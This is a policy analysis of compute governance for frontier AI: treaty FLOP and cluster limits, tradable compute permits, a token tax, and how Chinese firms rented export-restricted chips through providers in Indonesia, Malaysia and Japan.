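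The 4×10^25 FLOP model would be at forty times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low on purpose because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. By their count, 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. Many of these have public weights that governments can't recall, so the proposed treaty limits further training separately. Developers would count operations both as performed and as their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, then use the higher figure, so they couldn't reduce their count by choosing a different number format.

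Enforcing a FLOP limit requires finding the chips that could be used to exceed it. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared site open to inspection. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected.

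The 16-H100 limit on unregistered clusters fits the FLOP limits. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 1.6×10^16 FLOP per second. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. An unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run that requires approval, but it would take impractically long to reach the prohibited level.

Many small clusters could get around the time limit by working together. A hundred of them, with 1,600 chips in all, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if the distance between them didn't slow them down. The draft counts chips networked for the same job as one cluster, even if they are in different places, and restricts research into distributed training. Its weak point would be detection, because Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and probably those with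 10,000, but are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100.

Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research that makes training more efficient. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 4×10^21 after five years. Anyone could then train it without telling the coalition. The treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would bring in smaller clusters that are harder to find. The restrictions are controversial, as they acknowledge, and much harder to verify than a chip register. But without them, the compute limit would become ineffective within a few years.

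Whose compute it is matters less inside the coalition, because each member must stop prohibited runs by anyone in its jurisdiction, the limits are the same in every member country, and all reports go to one technical body. A developer that moved a run from one member to another would face the same limit and the same inspectors, so it would gain only by moving to a country outside the treaty.

### States that do not join

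Under the draft, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, but the coalition would by default refuse sales to other countries. The draft controls chipmaking machines more tightly, even among members, because a country that built its own chip industry and then left could keep producing chips for years. Scher and colleagues think chip production can be monitored because it is so concentrated. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues also note that China has a growing supply chain of its own.

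A company in a non-member country could still rent chips in a member country. Inspectors would monitor those chips like any others, so the company could use existing AI services but not train above the limit. The proposal treats renting as safer than owning because the chips stay where inspectors can see them. Scher and colleagues leave open the option of banning these rentals too, which would put more pressure on non-members to join but could also encourage them to find their own chips.

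If sanctions and other pressure failed, the draft would permit "protective actions" against any country trying to develop superintelligence, from sabotaging computer systems to destroying data centres by military force. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the precedent of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

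In 2025, Haydn Belfield proposed a less restrictive condition on access to chips than the draft treaty's, which requires countries to give up the largest training runs. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import advanced chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. That regulation could include risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres use their chips. Frontier training would continue under supervision, and another of his proposals is a joint project in which the United States and its allies would carry it out.

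I expect Belfield's offer to attract more countries because it requires less of them, but it also provides less assurance. A certificate shows that a country has rules and a regulator. The agency would still have to find out whether a run by one of that country's companies in a foreign data centre appeared in anyone's reports.

### What makes an allowance enforceable

An allowance needs a named holder, a unit that someone can measure, and a body that can cut off the holder's supply.

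| Scheme | Holder | Unit | What the supervising body can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, country allocation | All buyers in the country together | TPP of licensed chips | Further licences |
| Diffusion Rule, validated companies | A company; for the ratios, its whole corporate group | TPP of chips owned | Validated status and further chips |
| 2026 limit on sales to China | The exporter | TPP shipped, by chip model | Further licences |
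| Draft treaty | Each member state | FLOP per run and H100-equivalents per cluster | Chips, and if necessary access to rented ones |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Each member state | Set by its certified regulation | Imported chips |

The country allocation was weakest on the first point. Because all buyers drew on the same total, a company that ordered early could use up its competitors' share, and a careful company gained nothing by holding back. A validated company had its own allocation, which it could lose by breaking the conditions.

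Officials must choose between a unit they can easily count and one that is closer to what they want to limit. The bureau can count chips from shipping records, but those records don't show what the chips computed. The draft treaty limits FLOP, which is closer to its aim but requires inspectors inside the data centres.

Cutting off the supply of chips works slowly against anyone who already has them. A country that had filled its allocation with 50,000 H100s could keep training on them after the bureau stopped issuing licences, probably for several years. A provider can disconnect a renter the same day. Rented compute is therefore easier to cut off than owned compute, if the regulator has authority over the provider and knows who the customer is.

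The body also has to be willing to act. The Diffusion Rule named its validated companies, measured their chips and relied on a strong position in chip supply, yet one government could abandon it within four months. The draft treaty would be harder to drop, but the United States and China must both agree to inspect a suspected site, so either could block an inspection of its own data centres.

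## Tradable compute permits and how they differ from emissions trading

Holders of allowances under the Diffusion Rule could not sell them. Two proposals from 2026, neither of which has been implemented, would let companies trade their allowances, as California lets electricity importers do. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, designed his to reduce the risks of the most powerful models. Marco Bornstein and Amrit Singh Bedi designed theirs to get AI companies to save energy and to let smaller companies compete.

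### A cap on high-stakes training runs

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph outlines a scheme in which a regulator uses compute thresholds and other signs of capability to decide which training runs are high-stakes. The regulator caps the total compute for those runs in each period and auctions permits, which developers can then trade. Random audits and rising penalties are meant to make compliance cheaper than evasion.

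The number of permits a developer needs also depends on a risk multiplier based on independent evaluations. Suppose a developer plans a run of 4×10^25 FLOP. If evaluators consider its safeguards weak and set the multiplier at 1.5, it needs permits for 6×10^25 FLOP. If it improves its security and testing and the multiplier falls to 0.75, it needs permits for only 3×10^25 FLOP. At an assumed price of $5 million per 10^25 FLOP, the improvements save it $15 million in permits. Christoph compares this to banking rules that require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets.

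With a multiplier, the number of permits no longer fixes the total amount of compute. If the regulator issues permits for 20×10^25 FLOP and every developer earns a multiplier of 0.75, together they can perform almost 27×10^25 FLOP, a third more than the nominal limit. The regulator could issue fewer permits to compensate, but it would have to predict the multipliers before the auction. Evaluators also can't test a model before it exists, so they would have to judge the developer by its earlier models and its plans, or the regulator would have to wait until after training to determine how many permits the developer must surrender.

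Christoph prefers regulating compute to regulating capabilities because measuring capabilities involves subjective judgements. But the multiplier reintroduces those judgements, and because money depends on them, a developer would have good reason to dispute whether the multiplier should be 0.75 or 1.5.

### Free allowances for inference

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would leave training alone. They consider a cap on all AI computation harsh and unrealistic, and their scheme, in the revised version of May 2026 as well, covers only inference for consumers. Companies above a certain amount of compute would receive free allowances each year according to a formula borrowed from carbon markets:

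allowance = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of FLOP a company performs, perhaps averaged over two years, where in a carbon market it might be tonnes of steel. The benchmark is the amount of power a reasonably efficient company needs per FLOP. Existing carbon schemes have set their benchmarks at 90% of the industry average or at the level of the most efficient tenth of companies. The assistance factor is normally 1. A regulator can raise it to discourage a company from moving abroad or to reward clean energy, and lower it to penalise dirty energy, past violations or monopolistic behaviour.

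Bornstein and Bedi express the benchmark in watts per FLOP. A watt measures a rate of energy use, so an annual allowance needs a unit of energy, such as the megawatt-hour (MWh). The table assumes a benchmark of 0.5 MWh per 10^21 FLOP and companies that each perform 10^26 FLOP of inference a year.

| Company | Assistance factor | Energy needed per 10^21 FLOP (MWh) | Allowance (MWh) | Energy used (MWh) | Surplus or shortfall (MWh) |
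|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 1 | 0.4 | 50,000 | 40,000 | +10,000 |
| Inefficient | 1 | 0.6 | 50,000 | 60,000 | −10,000 |
| Inefficient, with past violations | 0.9 | 0.6 | 45,000 | 60,000 | −15,000 |

Without trading, the efficient company could perform 1.25×10^26 FLOP on its allowance, and the inefficient company with a clean record only about 0.83×10^26. If the efficient company sells 10,000 MWh of its allowance to that company, both can perform 10^26 FLOP. A company may also bank unused allowances for later years.

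Although the scheme is called cap-and-trade, the formula doesn't fix a total. If every company doubles its output, every allowance doubles too once the new figures enter the average. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall each year and reduce the total number of FLOP. But if companies become more efficient as fast as the benchmark falls, they can perform as many FLOP as before. A regulator could set the total first and scale all the allowances down to fit it, but this would remove some of the protection that free allocation gives growing companies.

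### What the proof shows

Bornstein and Bedi present a proof that companies perform fewer FLOP under their scheme than without it. They assume that a company gains from using more compute, with diminishing returns, and pays a constant cost for each FLOP. With x for the number of FLOP, a for the cost of one and k for how quickly the returns diminish, the company maximises:

−1/x^k − ax

Without the scheme, the company's best choice of compute is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). Under the scheme, each FLOP also uses up an allowance the company could have sold at price b, so the best choice becomes x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)), which is smaller whenever b is above zero. With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, in the model's abstract units, compute use falls from 10 to about 7.1.

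The company's allowance doesn't affect that answer. With an allowance of 10 units, the company uses 7.1 and sells 2.9. With an allowance of 5, it still uses 7.1 and buys 2.1. A larger free allocation makes the company richer, but the permit price alone determines how much it computes.

The proof assumes that anyone can buy or sell any number of allowances at that fixed price. In a real market, each trade needs both a buyer and a seller. If a hundred identical companies each received allowances for 10 units of compute, all of them would want to sell, the price would drop to zero, and each would go on using 10 units. To reduce their use to 5 units each, the regulator would have to issue each company allowances for only 5, and the price would then rise to 0.03. The proof therefore shows that a positive price reduces compute use, but whether the scheme would produce a positive price depends on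 how many allowances the regulator issues.

The proof also assumes a single year with a fixed allocation, whereas the proposed formula gives a company more allowances when its output rises. In the table's example, the efficient company needs 0.4 MWh of allowances for another 10^21 FLOP and later receives 0.5 MWh for that output. If the price of allowances stays the same, the company gains by computing more. For a company exactly at the benchmark, the allowances used and received cancel out. The scheme would probably make companies more efficient, but its incentive to reduce compute is much weaker than the proof suggests.

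A limit on inference would also cover only part of what AI labs compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one frontier lab's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of compute spending was for purposes other than serving paying customers. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research or to customers. A lab that can move compute this way might respond to a limit on inference by training more. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, describes an option for enforcing a temporary pause that does the opposite, requiring companies to spend all their compute on inference.

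### What the two proposals mean for compute abroad

Christoph doesn't specify whose permits would cover a rented cluster in another country. According to *Joel Christoph*, a short World Economic Forum profile, his research includes how tradable permits can align safety incentives across jurisdictions, but his article deals with this only through mutual recognition of audits. That would spare a developer a second inspection but wouldn't settle how many permits it owes. For the 4×10^25 FLOP run with three quarters of its training abroad, a multiplier of 1 and a price of $5 million per 10^25 FLOP, the developer would pay $5 million under territorial counting and $20 million under purchaser counting.

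Bornstein and Bedi expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay for allowances. They call this "AI leakage" and propose free allocation as the remedy. This works fairly well for a company deciding whether to leave altogether, since it would lose its allowances by leaving, but less well for individual jobs. If the inefficient company in the table handles some of its users' requests on foreign chips, it saves 0.6 MWh of allowances per 10^21 FLOP now and loses 0.5 MWh of later allocation. It still gains 0.1 MWh by moving the work, a sixth of what it would gain under an auction. The efficient company has an incentive to stay. Average efficiency at home would then improve partly because the least efficient work had moved abroad.

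They don't explain whether a domestic company would need allowances to run inference on rented foreign chips, or whether a foreign company would need them to serve domestic users. Both arrangements are easy to set up because requests and answers travel over the internet.

### Ten permits for 10^25, one run of 10^26

Weisbach (2023) treats it as a puzzle that trading systems are so deeply embedded in environmental law, and looks at what they would involve in fields such as bank regulation, zoning and the minimum wage. Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm to the climate whether a cement works in Spain or a power station in Poland emits it, so a regulator that has fixed the total need not care who holds the permits.

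The risk from training may depend on how much compute goes into a single model. Suppose ten companies hold permits for 10^25 FLOP each. If nine of them sell their permits to the tenth, it can legally train one model with 10^26 FLOP, although the total permitted compute hasn't changed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says 10^26 FLOP has become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny. The effect of these trades on total risk depends on how risk grows with the size of a run. The table sets the risk of one 10^25 FLOP run at 1.

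| If a run's risk grows with | Ten runs of 10^25 | One run of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| the square root of its compute | 10 | 3.2 |
| its compute | 10 | 10 |
| the square of its compute | 10 | 100 |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate, and the answer may depend on the danger. If the main worry is criminals stealing or misusing capable models, ten models in ten companies may be worse than one, because there are more places to steal from and more safeguards that can fail. If the main worry is a model with abilities no earlier model had, those abilities would appear in the large run. Christoph and the US state laws mostly address large runs, so the bottom row is more relevant to them.

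A regulator could build the size of the run into the risk multiplier, which Christoph bases on safeguards and the risk of misuse. If the multiplier were 1 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, 2 for 2×10^25 and so on, the buyer of all ten permits could train a model with only about 3.2×10^25. This would keep total risk constant if the bottom row is right. But a steep multiplier would also make it more profitable for developers to present one large run as several small ones, and Christoph already lists the splitting of workloads as a difficulty. Two runs of 2×10^25 would need permits for 8×10^25, while a single run of 4×10^25 would need permits for 16×10^25.

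If companies can bank permits, one can accumulate enough for a large training run without buying any. A company that receives permits for 2×10^25 FLOP a year and saves them can train a model with 10^26 FLOP in the fifth year. For a greenhouse gas that stays in the air for centuries, it matters little whether a company emits a tonne this year or in five years, but compute permits saved over several years can all be used to train a single model.

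Permits would also have few potential buyers, since only a handful of companies can train at the frontier. A rich developer could buy more permits than it needs in order to keep a rival from training. The regulator could limit how many each company may hold, but the limit would have to apply to corporate groups and partnerships, so the regulator would again have to find out who is behind a contract.

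### Copies and better algorithms

Bringing a trained model back into the regulated area costs almost nothing. Power plants burn more fuel for each delivery of electricity to California, so the state can charge importers for each one. A foreign developer trains a model once and can then license the same file to any number of companies. If twenty domestic companies license a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP, charging each of them for the full amount gives 80×10^25, twenty times the compute actually used. Charging only the first company makes it pay the other nineteen's share. Under market counting, a regulator could charge the foreign developer once, when it first offers the model. If anyone can download the model's weights, there may be no seller to charge.

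Better algorithms weaken a compute cap even if everyone obeys it. A developer that finds a better training method gets a more capable model from the same FLOP, whereas a power company that switches to cleaner technology can generate more electricity while the emissions cap still limits its pollution. If training efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues report, the regulator would have to cut the compute cap by two thirds every year to hold capability constant. Pistillo and colleagues recommend a mechanism for updating compute thresholds, but cutting a cap that fast would wipe out most of the value of permits that companies had just bought.

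Permit trading may also speed this up, since a price on compute rewards developers who use less. Bornstein and Bedi see that as the purpose of the scheme, and cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that found cheaper ways to train and run models while US export controls limited its access to chips. For a regulator worried about dangerous capabilities, the same incentive weakens the cap. Efficiency gains also make banking permits more attractive, because the compute covered by a permit saved for two years would achieve as much as nine times that compute does today. Permits that expire after a year would remove that gain.

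### What the meter leaves out

Christoph is right that cloud providers' bills make compute easier to measure than many things governments regulate. But if permits cover only training or only inference, the regulator also has to consider what the compute was used for, whereas a carbon regulator can count a factory's emissions without considering what it was making.

Cloud providers can usually tell training from inference, but Gan points out that it is harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and the same experiment can be both. If safety research were exempt from permits, developers would probably start describing much of their work as safety research. A scheme that charged for all compute would avoid these arguments, but it would also charge a hospital for running a diagnostic model, which has little to do with the dangers Christoph wants to reduce.

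### Why credits for foreign compute invite shuffling

A government with a permit scheme might let companies use credits for compute bought abroad. A credit could certify that a foreign data centre meets safety standards, so that its customers need fewer permits at home. This would encourage foreign providers to improve their standards and spare developers from paying twice if the other country has its own scheme. But providers could also use the credits for contract shuffling.

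Suppose a foreign provider sells 100 million chip-hours a year. Its data centre has several halls, all with the same H100-class chips running at 40% utilisation. An auditor has certified the halls that supply 40 million of those hours, because the provider checks its customers there and protects their model weights. The home regulator requires permits only for the uncertified hours. At first, the provider assigns jobs to whichever hall has room, so each customer gets 40% of its hours from certified halls.

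| | Certified hours (million) | Uncertified hours (million) | Compute needing permits (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated buyers, at first | 16 | 24 | 3.5 |
| All other customers, at first | 24 | 36 | none |
| Regulated buyers, after reassignment | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| All other customers, after reassignment | 0 | 60 | none |

The provider then gives all the certified hours to regulated buyers and the rest to everyone else. The regulated buyers no longer need permits, which saves them about $17 million at a permit price of $5 million per 10^25 FLOP. The provider can collect some of that saving by charging more for certified hours. The same number of chips still run for the same time, and the customers train the same models. No one has made a false claim, and an auditor inspecting the certified halls would find everything in order.

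The reassignment does protect the regulated buyers' weights better, and leaves other customers' weights less protected. If the buyers' demand led the provider to bring another hall up to standard, that would be an improvement, like a new wind farm built for a Californian utility. But the credit as described is the same for existing certified hours as for new ones.

California has struggled to stop such swaps, and they would be easier with compute. Two utilities have to agree to exchange electricity, and transmission lines limit how much they can move. A cloud provider controls both sides of a compute swap and can use scheduling software to reassign customers between identical machines.

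Credits for unused compute would be worse. Bornstein and Bedi explain that in a credit programme, every company that stays below a baseline receives the difference as credits, so the number of credits has no upper limit. Suppose ten foreign start-ups each get a baseline of 10^25 FLOP and use only 0.2×10^25. Together they add 2×10^25 FLOP to the world's compute and earn credits for 8×10^25, which they sell to developers in the regulated country. If those developers use the credits to train beyond their cap, total compute rises by 10×10^25 FLOP. Christoph acknowledges that questionable offsets like these have been a problem in carbon markets.

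### Possible repairs

A limit on compute per run prevents a company from concentrating its permits in one model. With a ceiling of 3×10^25 FLOP, a company holding permits for 10^26 would have to spread them over at least four models. *Keep the Future Human*, a proposal to prevent runaway superintelligence, combines a hard cap on the compute that goes into one neural network with a limit on the rate of computation. Such a ceiling requires defining where one run ends and another begins. It also does not cover systems built from several models, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper gives as a reason to regulate companies instead. Still, a ceiling per run is probably the most useful addition to Christoph's scheme. It would shrink the market, but the trades it blocks are the ones most likely to increase risk.

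Requiring an audit before accepting foreign credits helps only if the auditor looks at the provider's whole business. In the worked case, the regulator could credit every buyer with the provider's average. Since 40% of the provider's hours are certified, a buyer would need permits for 60% of its own hours, whichever hall it used. The regulated buyers would owe permits for 24 million hours, the same as before the reassignment. The provider could still put its certified halls into a separate company, so the average would have to cover the corporate group. Two independent providers could also exchange customers, which would be harder to prevent.

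As with California's imports, a conservative default value discourages buyers from hiding information but can require too many permits from honest ones. For foreign compute without measurements, the regulator could assume that the chips ran at peak speed for every hour booked. The 24 million uncertified hours would then count as 8.6×10^25 FLOP instead of 3.5×10^25, so buyers would press their providers for measured figures. The default wouldn't prevent the reassignment of certified hours, and the regulator couldn't apply it to rentals it doesn't know about.

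If a credit turns out to be false, the regulator could require the buyer to replace it with permits and pay a penalty. The regulator has authority over the buyer, and the buyer could demand guarantees from the provider. The penalty must be large if audits are rare. If an auditor catches one false claim in ten, a company that saves $17 million by making a false claim expects to lose money only if being caught costs more than $170 million. A start-up with few assets might take the risk and go bankrupt if it is caught. The regulator could require a deposit, but that would exclude some small companies that could have complied.

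The simplest fix is to offer no foreign credits and require a permit for every FLOP a corporate group uses, at home or abroad. The provider in the worked case would then gain nothing by moving customers between halls. Developers could still avoid the requirement by having an independent company sign the lease, and the scheme would still not cover foreign rivals. A developer would also pay for two sets of permits when using compute in a country with its own scheme, unless the two governments agreed to recognise each other's permits.

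Recognizing another country's permits can weaken a country's own cap. Suppose one country caps compute at 10×10^25 FLOP, and another issues permits for 30×10^25 although its companies need only 15×10^25. If the first country accepts the second's permits, its companies can buy the spare 15×10^25 and use up to 25×10^25, so the first country's effective limit depends on how many permits the second issues.

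### The case for trading

The ordinary economic argument for trading still applies. Suppose one developer could earn $30 million from another 10^25 FLOP, while a second would earn only $5 million from the last 10^25 FLOP it has permits for. If permits can't be traded, the second developer keeps the compute. If it can sell those permits to the first, both are better off, by a combined $25 million, and the regulator doesn't need to know their business plans. The losses from a ban on trading grow when companies' needs change faster than an agency can revise its allocations, which is likely in AI.

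The regulator could tell from the permit price whether the cap restrains anyone. In the EU's carbon market, which opened in 2005, governments issued too many permits and the price crashed, and they later tightened the cap. Christoph notes that the emissions it covers have since fallen by about 47%, though other climate policies contributed. The regulator could also see from a high price how much developers stand to gain from evasion, which should help it decide how many auditors to employ.

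The price of compute is harder to interpret than the price of a permit would be, because buyers want different things from an hour of chip time. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) describes a planned exchange built around auctions, in which one buyer can ask for an uninterrupted block of time and another can accept interruptions for urgent jobs. A permit for 10^25 FLOP is the same product for every buyer, so its price would be easier to compare over time.

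Auctions also raise money. At $5 million per 10^25 FLOP, permits for 20×10^25 FLOP would bring in $100 million. Christoph would use part of the revenue to pay for auditors and evaluation facilities in countries that lack them, which could make more foreign data centres auditable. Bornstein and Bedi forgo this revenue by giving allowances away for free, so that companies are under less pressure to leave.

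Trading suits Bornstein and Bedi's environmental aim better than Christoph's, since it makes no difference to the climate whether ten companies or one used the electricity. But if the aim is to reduce emissions, a carbon price on power plants is more direct. It would charge a data centre running on coal power more than one running on hydropower, without needing an assistance factor.

### Taxing tokens where people use them

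Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose to study a tax on the tokens that AI companies sell. They worry that automation will shrink the income from taxes on labour, and that most of the profit from AI will go to the few countries that host the companies and their chips. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill, due in the country where the customer uses the model. If the rate were 10%, an AI company that sold $100 million of tokens to consumers in Greece would owe Greece $10 million, even if its chips were in Arizona.

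A token tax avoids much of the trouble with compute abroad. A tax on data-centre electricity gives companies a reason to build elsewhere, an objection Bornstein and Bedi make to a proposed charge of $0.052 per kilowatt-hour. Moving the chips doesn't change what a company owes under a token tax, because the tax office needs to know only where the customer is. The tax resembles market counting, except that it puts a charge on sales instead of setting a threshold for the model.

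Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the figures, first by trying to verify the number of tokens from outside the model. If that failed, the provider would apply a standard figure for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model generates its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have yet to solve the first two steps, so for now the scheme would depend on the audits, the most intrusive step. An AI company can split the same text into tokens in different ways, or hide the tokens a model uses while reasoning.

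They prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOP partly because efficiency gains don't reduce the number of tokens. If a company halves the computation needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a FLOP tax falls by half, while the number of tokens stays the same. But their tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue also falls if competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers.

The proposal is less clear about business customers. Irwin and colleagues want to tax only final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt. A company that replaces its accountants with an AI model would pay no token tax, although lost revenue from labour taxes is one of the main reasons for the proposal. They also see a serious gap in companies' ability to run published models on their own chips, but this matters much less if business use is exempt. To close the gap, they suggest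 monitoring the hardware and keeping an international register of advanced chips.

Tokens also face a diplomatic obstacle, because most large AI companies are American or Chinese. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over tokens. They think countries acting together could resist it more easily than one country alone.

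A token tax would do little to limit training. A developer could train a model with 10^26 FLOP, keep it for its own research and owe nothing. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining their tax with a tax on FLOP, which could cover the training run. As with permits, the government would then have to decide whether a developer owes tax on the chips it rents in another country.

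## How Chinese firms rented restricted chips in other countries

Suppose ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, wanted to buy 1,000 of Nvidia's best chips for its own data centre in Malaysia. Since November 2023, the seller would have needed a US export licence. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips, put them in the same building and rented them all to ByteDance, nearly everyone assumed the deal was legal, even though the same engineers would be using the same chips. Chinese companies made several large deals of this kind, which together are the best-documented case of a compute restriction losing much of its effect through rental.

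### Why renting did not count as exporting

Long before anyone trained large AI models on rented chips, an enquirer asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) whether export rules covered companies that let customers run programs on their machines over the internet. BIS (2009) said no in an advisory opinion, which is a letter applying the rules to the facts the enquirer describes. It reasoned that the provider ships nothing to the customer, so the provider didn't have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception was for providers that knew their service would directly assist work on missiles or on chemical or biological weapons.

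The opinion also narrowed an existing limit on remote use. Exporters could ship some computers without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud in which jobs move among many machines and nobody can tell which one a customer has used. That reasoning suits shared servers better than today's large AI rentals, because a provider knows which machines a customer is using when that customer reserves dozens of racks for itself.

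BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same logic to software. A foreign user sends data to an American server and gets processed data back, but never receives the program. DeButts (2014) counts the 2014 opinion as the third of its kind, after those of 2009 and 2011.

### Chips "for an entity" headquartered in China

In October 2023 BIS began requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if the chips were "for an entity" whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, were in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through a Malaysian subsidiary. BIS did not specify in the rule whether chips that a Malaysian provider bought to serve a Chinese customer were "for" that customer.

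The law firm Covington, in *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), told clients that the rule placed no restrictions on companies renting out infrastructure. BIS asked the public for comments on cloud access for developing AI models, according to Baker McKenzie (2023), another law firm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advised against restricting American providers' services to Chinese customers. One of its reasons was that the headquarters test already covered the most worrying case, Chinese cloud companies with their own data centres abroad.

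The AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters requirement for the most advanced chips to a different part of the regulations. When BIS decided not to enforce the rule, companies were unsure whether the older headquarters requirement still applied. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that it did, so sellers still needed a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains this history and mentions no restriction on renting.

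Under the guidance, "bona fide" operators of data centres that already had chips could keep using them until further notice. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2026), this included data centres that might have received chips without a required licence.

BIS's one threat against rentals for military purposes came in May 2025. It warned that it could blacklist foreign companies that trained models for Chinese clients if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, even if nobody had broken an export rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial chatbots.

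When BIS issued its remote-access rule in November 2026, it said the 2023 wording had already covered some of these rentals. National Law Review (2026) treats this as a retroactive prohibition that will surprise many companies. The claim is also hard to accept because BIS requested comments in 2023 on what to do about cloud access.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta, where INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, was using them remotely. The deal had four steps:

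1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Aivres itself is American, so Nvidia could supply it.
2. Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for the computing power.
3. Aivres sold 32 server racks containing the chips to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, for about $100 million. Fudzilla dates the sale to mid-2024 and reports that Indosat bought the racks only once the Chinese customer was in place.
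4. Indosat kept the racks in Jakarta and rented their use to INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and health.

Tom's Hardware reports that lawyers considered the arrangement legal. Nvidia sold to Aivres, an American company, which sold to Indosat, an Indonesian one, and Indosat exported nothing to Shanghai. Yet the order of events suggests that the chips were for INF Tech in the ordinary sense, since Indosat apparently would not have bought them otherwise. All three outlets were relaying the Journal's investigation, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the details.

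*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes 2,300 Blackwell chips, the size of INF Tech's cluster, as enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about eight weeks, but would need a year and a half to reach 10^26. INF Tech could therefore have trained a large model, but probably not one that competed with the newest models from leading American developers.

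### Larger deals in Malaysia and Japan

ByteDance's plans were much bigger. It was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 500 Blackwell systems with some 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Reuters summarised on 12 March 2026. Aolani would formally own and operate the cluster, and Aivres would again supply the servers. ByteDance was also considering about 7,000 more B200s in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware.

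The hardware in Malaysia would probably cost more than $2.5 billion, while Aolani was operating about $100 million worth. It is unclear who would pay for expanding to 25 times that size. If ByteDance provided the money, for example through a large advance payment, Aolani's ownership would be little more than a formality. Nvidia held that ByteDance could use the cluster as long as Aolani complied with export controls in building it. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* notes that even the looser rules of January 2026 barred the sale of these chips to China.

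Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. The problem therefore extended beyond Southeast Asia to Japan, which was in the Diffusion Rule's favoured group.

The last column of the table gives the size of each deal in H100 equivalents, based on total processing performance (TPP). A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, roughly 2.3 times that of an H100.

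| Renter | Provider | Server supplier | Chips | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | Aivres | 2,300 | 5,200 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Aolani Cloud, Malaysia | Aivres | 36,000 | 82,000 |
| Tencent | A Japanese cloud provider | Not named | 15,000 | 34,000 |

ByteDance's cluster alone would have exceeded the Diffusion Rule's three-year allocation for all of Malaysia by about 60%. At 40% utilisation, it could train the 4×10^25 FLOP model from the earlier example in two weeks.

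### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has published a reliable total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an article from May 2026, says that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and acquires but not of how much compute it rents. Cloud providers may track the figure, but they don't publish it and, as far as the article's author knows, don't give it to the US government. The article cites Epoch AI data showing that large American cloud companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022. The three deals in the table come to about 121,000, which would be 0.6% of all those sold. But these are only the deals that journalists happened to uncover, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total.

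Import figures are also of limited use for estimating how many chips Chinese firms rented. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are regularly cited among the top ten importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. But a ranking doesn't give the number of chips, and chips in Malaysia may serve local companies or American cloud providers as well as Chinese customers.

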